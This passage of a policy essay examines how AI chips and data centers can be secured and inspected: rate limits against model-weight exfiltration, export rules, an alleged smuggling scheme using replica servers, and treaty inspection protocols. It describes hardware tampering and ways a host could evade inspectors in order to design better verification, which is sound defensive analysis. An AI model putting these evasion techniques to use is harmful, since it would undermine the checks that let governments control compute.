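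Providers have a practical reason to focus on large-scale attacks, because inspecting a sample of servers is an inexpensive way to find widespread tampering but usually misses a single altered server. This protection is still useful to Apple's users because target diffusion limits what an attacker gains from one node.

It is much less useful for protecting the AI model itself. A server that runs a model has to hold the weights, or part of them, so an attacker may need to compromise only one machine or a small group. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that weights are terabytes in size, which makes them hard to take out unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues use this to design a defense that assumes an attacker has already got in. Hardware at the edge of the most protected network caps the outgoing data rate, whatever the software does. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte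 model would take

(2 × 10¹² × 8) / 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about six months, to leave. The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a recording out of the building, so the draft also requires tamper protection wherever accelerators handle unencrypted data, which may include erasing that data when a sensor trips.

The task force behind this draft wants AI companies to have the option of reaching this level by 2028 or 2029, so the draft does not describe current data centers. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the United States was still years from being able to protect such systems against hostile states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), however, says that purpose-built sites could be constructed now with proven technology. These sites would use strict partitioning and one-way network links, which would be hard to add to an ordinary cloud hall.

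### The best case for the controls

A team that intercepts a server at a depot has to open the crate, reach the processor or memory, clear the intrusion record, restore the original parts, replace a numbered seal and return the shipment before the delay looks suspicious. A well-prepared agency can probably do each of these, but doing all of them in one night, on a server model it may not have practiced on, is much harder. The operator can make this harder still by keeping some checks secret and choosing others at random.

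A state attacker also has to deceive, recruit or compel any outside observers. These observers help most when they work for another organization in another country, since an order from one government would not automatically bind them. A single order to Apple could cover all three of its ceremony teams, so its unnamed outside observer may be a stronger safeguard than the use of three teams.

Discovery can also harm a state. After the 2014 disclosure, Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama about the conduct of the company's own government, and Schneier recorded in *Entries Tagged "implants"* that Cisco later shipped equipment to fake addresses to foil interception. A state caught altering another country's servers could face expulsions, sanctions or the loss of export markets for its manufacturers.

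Losing the technique may deter an agency more. RAND explains that states reuse their tools, so each additional operation costs far less than the first. If one customer finds an implant and publishes a description of it, every other customer can look for the same device, and the agency may lose access in many places at once. A 10 percent chance of discovery could therefore protect even a single server, if the agency values the technique more than what that server holds. This deterrent depends on the finder keeping the hardware as evidence and telling others, but a cloud provider worried about its reputation has a reason to replace the server quietly.

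## Using these practices to check governed AI compute

Governed AI compute means AI chips and servers under a law, license or international agreement that limits their use in a way someone must be able to check. In a commercial cloud, the operator guards a server for a customer, but under export rules or an AI treaty, the operator or its government may itself need to be checked.

When the data center's owner is the party being checked, most of what makes tampering hard in a hyperscaler's hall is gone. The owner's staff control the host software, the repair tickets and the intrusion log, and they can leave a server's case open for a month while they copy an attestation key. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the data center is a disinterested party, which is no longer true here.

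A cloud customer mainly wants secrecy, while an export official or treaty inspector wants to know whether the declared chips are where the owner says they are, whether the owner has others, and what the chips are computing. But the owner has legitimate secrets, such as model weights and customer data, and an inspector may also be a spy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a TEE could help by letting a developer prove facts about a workload without revealing the model or its training data. It concludes that using TEEs this way on AI accelerators still requires research and development.

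### What the proposals assume about the hardware

US rules require a license to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade them by buying through companies in other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to check whether somebody has diverted an exported chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, and signals that reveal a chip's location. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post on the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose among them, and one would be enough. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering with these mechanisms.

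By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), but Congress had not yet passed it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). A location signal is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret, because a device at the approved address with a copy of the key could answer for a chip that had been moved elsewhere.

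A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A hall with 10,000 H100s would cross the threshold by renting about 7.5 percent of its capacity to such companies. Seals and board images can't detect this, because the violation depends on who uses the chips. Exporters have to rely on the data center's customer records and treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign.

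The same rule ended an arrangement for approving data centers in advance (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). That arrangement could have been a convenient place to require sealed servers. Malaysia is moving towards a declared inventory. Its trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA).

Proposals for international agreements would require more physical access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would place declared chip clusters under continuous on-site verification. The measures include tamper-proof cameras, limits on the speed of links between chips, and reruns of declared work. The draft compares this on-site verification to round-the-clock surveillance by nuclear inspectors and to US meat inspection, where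 slaughter can't proceed without an inspector on site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a registry of chip locations, six short-notice inspections, and five tamper-proof cameras. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of these measures to be enough for chips already under monitoring, because in the worst case the operator can cut power to the whole facility. That fallback fails if the operator refuses. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not disputes over law and sovereignty, the grounds on which a reluctant government would resist.

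| Proposal | What the verifier has to establish | Physical assurance it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Export-compliance audit | The servers are still at the approved address | The serial numbers belong to the machines that carry them |
| Location signal | The chip that answers is in an allowed country | Nobody has copied the chip's key |
| Declared chip inventory | Every declared chip is present, and there are no others | Nobody can copy a chip's identity or hide a large site |
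| Limit on training | The chips run only permitted work | The owner can't alter the chips, the measuring devices or the cables |

### Dummy servers in a US export case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers while posing as the final user. A shipping company repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes and sent many of them on to China. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro, is not a defendant.

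Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. The team recorded 2,107 servers in an August 2025 audit, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China chip war* reports that the auditor was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, allegedly sent him photos and videos of the replicas with their fake labels.

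The Commerce Department inspected the supposed stock in December 2025. The day before, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas while surveillance cameras recorded them. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer. The deception doesn't seem to have cleared the buyer. TechRadar reports that the department had warned the manufacturer about diversion before the inspection and put a hold on the buyer's shipments afterward.

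Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant remains at large. The details above come from the indictment, and no court has tested them against Liaw.

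If the account is accurate, even simple versions of commercial practice would have exposed the scheme. A replica has no working processor, so it can't sign a random number with a key that the chip maker certified. If all the servers were replicas, testing one would have been enough. If only one in ten was a replica, an inspector who switched on 29 of the 2,107 servers, chosen at random, would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

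The inspector would have to disconnect the server from outside networks first. Otherwise a small computer inside a replica could relay the request to the real machine, probably with too little delay for the inspector to detect.

The party under inspection chose what to show in the alleged photographs, and better cameras wouldn't solve that problem. The day it had to prepare for the government visit matters as much. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects to the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act because it permits inspections on a regular schedule, which operators could prepare for. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits as well as scheduled ones.

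In a case with a simpler disguise, prosecutors in Houston allege that a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a brand that didn't exist, according to EconoTimes. In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips reached China. Gigabyte, another server maker, said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had gone to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026)). Shipping records can identify the customer who has to explain a missing server, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing.

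### Which practices transfer

Most of the practices in a commercial cloud can still work when the operator is the suspect, provided that someone else controls the evidence.

| Practice | What has to change for an uncooperative operator |
|---|---|
| Component ledger | The chip maker supplies the entries directly, and both sides keep a copy |
| Provisioning ceremony | The inspector holds one of the signing keys and repeats the checks from independent records |
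| Seals | Both sides seal each server, and the inspector keeps the reference photographs |
| Sampling of boards | Both sides take part in the random choice, and the inspector brings the scanner |
| Reference images | They come from the maker or from boards the inspector took apart, never from the operator |
| Tamper switches and logs | The sensors report to the inspector, with keys the operator can't reach |
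| Proof of location | The inspector signs the statement after seeing the machine |
| Guarded building | It still keeps strangers out, but the guards work for the suspect |
| Reputation | No change makes it reliable |
| Target diffusion | No change makes it useful |

The ledger is the easiest of these practices to apply to governed AI compute. Apple's ledger for its servers in Google Cloud is the closest commercial example of one organization checking another's hardware, though Google helped build the system and is bound by a contract. A treaty inspector would need the same information from a host that doesn't want to provide it, so the chip maker would have to report each chip's identity and first buyer.

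Random selection needs some care because each side has reason to distrust the other. The host could steer the inspector away from altered servers, and the inspector could steer the search towards a server that holds something valuable. They can choose together as follows:

1. The host picks a secret number *a* and the inspector picks a secret number *b*, both at random between 0 and *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of servers.
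2. Each adds a long random string to its number and gives the other a hash of the two.
3. Once both have the other's hash, they reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's match the hash.
4. They inspect server (*a* + *b*) mod *N*.

The result is random if either side chose honestly. The hashes prevent the side that reveals last from changing its number after seeing the other's. A side that dislikes the result can still refuse to reveal, so the agreement has to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

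Sensors are harder to adapt to these checks. A standard lid switch reports to the baseboard management controller, which the operator administers and can replace. An inspector would need a separate sensor with its own battery and key. The operator would hold that sensor between visits, so it would have to erase its key if anyone opened it. Seals are also vulnerable to tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, and suggests layering several kinds of protection.

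Reputation does not protect against cheating when a government orders a data center to cheat, because the government can compensate the data center for the loss and may punish it for refusing. Apple's target diffusion also fails, because it assumes that most servers have not been tampered with, and an owner can tamper with all of them.

### A hall of 10,000 accelerators

The example here is a hall of 1,250 servers with eight accelerators each, 10,000 in total, under an agreement that permits only declared work. The host admits a foreign inspector because refusing would breach the agreement, but it offers no more access than it must and may cheat. The chips come from a company in a third country that neither side controls. The failure rates and error margins below are assumptions.

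| Stage | What the host does | What the inspector has to witness or do | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Declares its order | Gets the chip identities from the maker and seals the crates with it | Changes the maker made inside the chips |
| Delivery | Opens the crates and racks the servers | Checks the seals, and has every accelerator sign a random number while the hall is offline | A device that leaves the chips' keys intact |
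| Board inspection | Provides a room and watches the scan | Scans jointly selected servers with its own equipment | Servers outside the sample |
| Certification | Adds its seal and signature | Adds its own seal, sensor and signature | Seals that the host has learned to copy |
| Operation | Runs the declared work | Reads the sensors, power meters and network taps, and visits unannounced | Forbidden work that resembles declared work |
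| Repair | Replaces the failed part | Watches the case open and close, tests the removed part and signs the new record | Openings that the sensor missed |
| Disposal | Destroys the chips | Matches each chip to the ledger and watches its destruction | Copies of keys made earlier |

The inspector has to be present whenever a server is open and can't rely on a photograph the host takes afterwards, because someone can fit an interposer in a few minutes.

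Board inspection is feasible if the host would have to alter many servers to gain anything. If it had altered 125 of the 1,250, the inspector would need to examine only 29 for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. If it had altered 13, the inspector would need to examine about 256, which would take about 64 hours at 15 minutes each. These figures assume that the inspector recognizes every altered server it examines.

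Repairs determine how often the inspector has to be there. If 5 percent of the hall's 10,000 accelerators fail each year, it needs 500 repairs, or between one and two a day. The host would probably object to waiting for a foreign official each time. If the inspector instead comes once a week and the host saves up the repairs, about ten per visit, a failed accelerator waits three and a half days on average. Even if all eight accelerators in the server stop in the meantime, the hall loses 500 × 8 × 3.5 = 14,000 accelerator-days a year out of 3.65 million, or about 0.4 percent. The delay therefore gives the host little reason to open a server without the inspector.

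A host that tampers with a server can claim the alarm was false. At a site with about 1,200 sensors, if 1 percent of them raise a false alarm each year, the inspector has to respond about once a month. The host can trigger many more on purpose until the inspector stops coming quickly. The agreement needs a rule that doesn't require proof of intent, such as idling any server with an unexplained alarm until both sides have examined it, so that the host loses the use of a server when it triggers a false alarm.

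Power meters help find undeclared chips in the same building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the power a data center should need for its declared chips with the power it draws. For a hall that draws about 10 megawatts, a comparison accurate to 1 percent leaves an uncertainty of 100 kilowatts, enough to hide about 100 accelerators, or 12 servers. An inspector would have to look for those in person.

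Power and network measurements also offer clues about what work the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes sensors and network taps outside the chips. Hidden work would make declared work look unnecessarily slow or push power use above what the declared work needs. Both sides have to trust these devices, since a tap that records a sample of the traffic could also be a good spying tool. One solution is for the inspector to bring ten identical taps. The host installs one at random and takes the other nine apart. If the inspector had doctored one, the host would have a 90 percent chance of finding it, assuming the host recognizes the alteration.

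The largest remaining gap is compute outside the inspected hall. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so the inspected hall would be near the limit. The host could keep a second hall half that size, which satellites might miss. Ownership records would narrow the search, since the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the chips, and a ledger that starts with new chips wouldn't locate the rest.

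The host can also expel the inspector. In 2002, North Korea removed the seals and disabled the cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed at its nuclear site, then sent the inspectors home. This made it clear that monitoring had ended, but the seals could not prevent what followed. An inspector who wants more than a warning needs a way to control the chips remotely, such as a license that must be regularly renewed for them to keep working. The host would then have a reason to attack the license mechanism inside the chips.

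### Is commercial practice a sound starting point?

One argument for building on commercial practice is that it already exists. NVIDIA's H100 has a TEE on the accelerator, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes as the most relevant current implementation for AI governance. Server makers sign component records, and at least one large company certifies servers in front of a witness. The smuggling case suggests that a basic identity check would be much better than reading labels.

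Limits on training can also tolerate more undetected tampering than promises of privacy can. One altered server can expose all of a cloud customer's data, but a host that wants to train a forbidden model needs hundreds or thousands of accelerators, and random inspection is good at finding tampering on that scale. If each report counts only for the chip that signed it, a stolen key lets the host falsify reports about only one server.

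The opposing argument is that commercial practice makes mass tampering expensive mainly for outsiders. An owner could put a $200 interposer in each of the 1,250 servers for $250,000, a tiny fraction of the price of the hall. The chip makers don't promise protection against such attacks, and only the inspector's presence makes them risky for the owner.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this objection with a design that does not rely on the servers at all. The verifier records a hash and a time for all traffic on the link between the data center and the outside world. If asked later, the host has to show that its declared work matches that record. Both sides can watch this one connection instead of 1,250 servers. This makes the perimeter more important, though, because a hidden cable or a box of drives carried out by hand would bypass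 the record. Seals, searches and witnessed repairs would still be necessary, but around the hall's cables and doors.

Others would build the protection into new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a separate processor that can enforce rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the chips' secrets and can optionally disable the AI chip permanently. This would keep both the owner and outsiders from accessing the memory bus. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that nobody has publicly broken comparable devices from IBM and the company Private Machines, but that their resistance to state-backed attackers is unclear. AI chips also produce far more heat than the processors such enclosures usually protect, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible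 AI Development* (2025) lists as a research problem how to remove that heat without weakening the enclosure.

The critics are right that when the host is a state, reports from servers that the state owns should not be the main evidence that it is obeying limits on training. Their objection is much weaker for export audits, which first need to establish that a real server is at the approved address. Even a successful enclosure would protect only future chips. For the 20.2 million frontier chips already in use, inspectors would have to rely on counting, sealing and measurements from outside the server.
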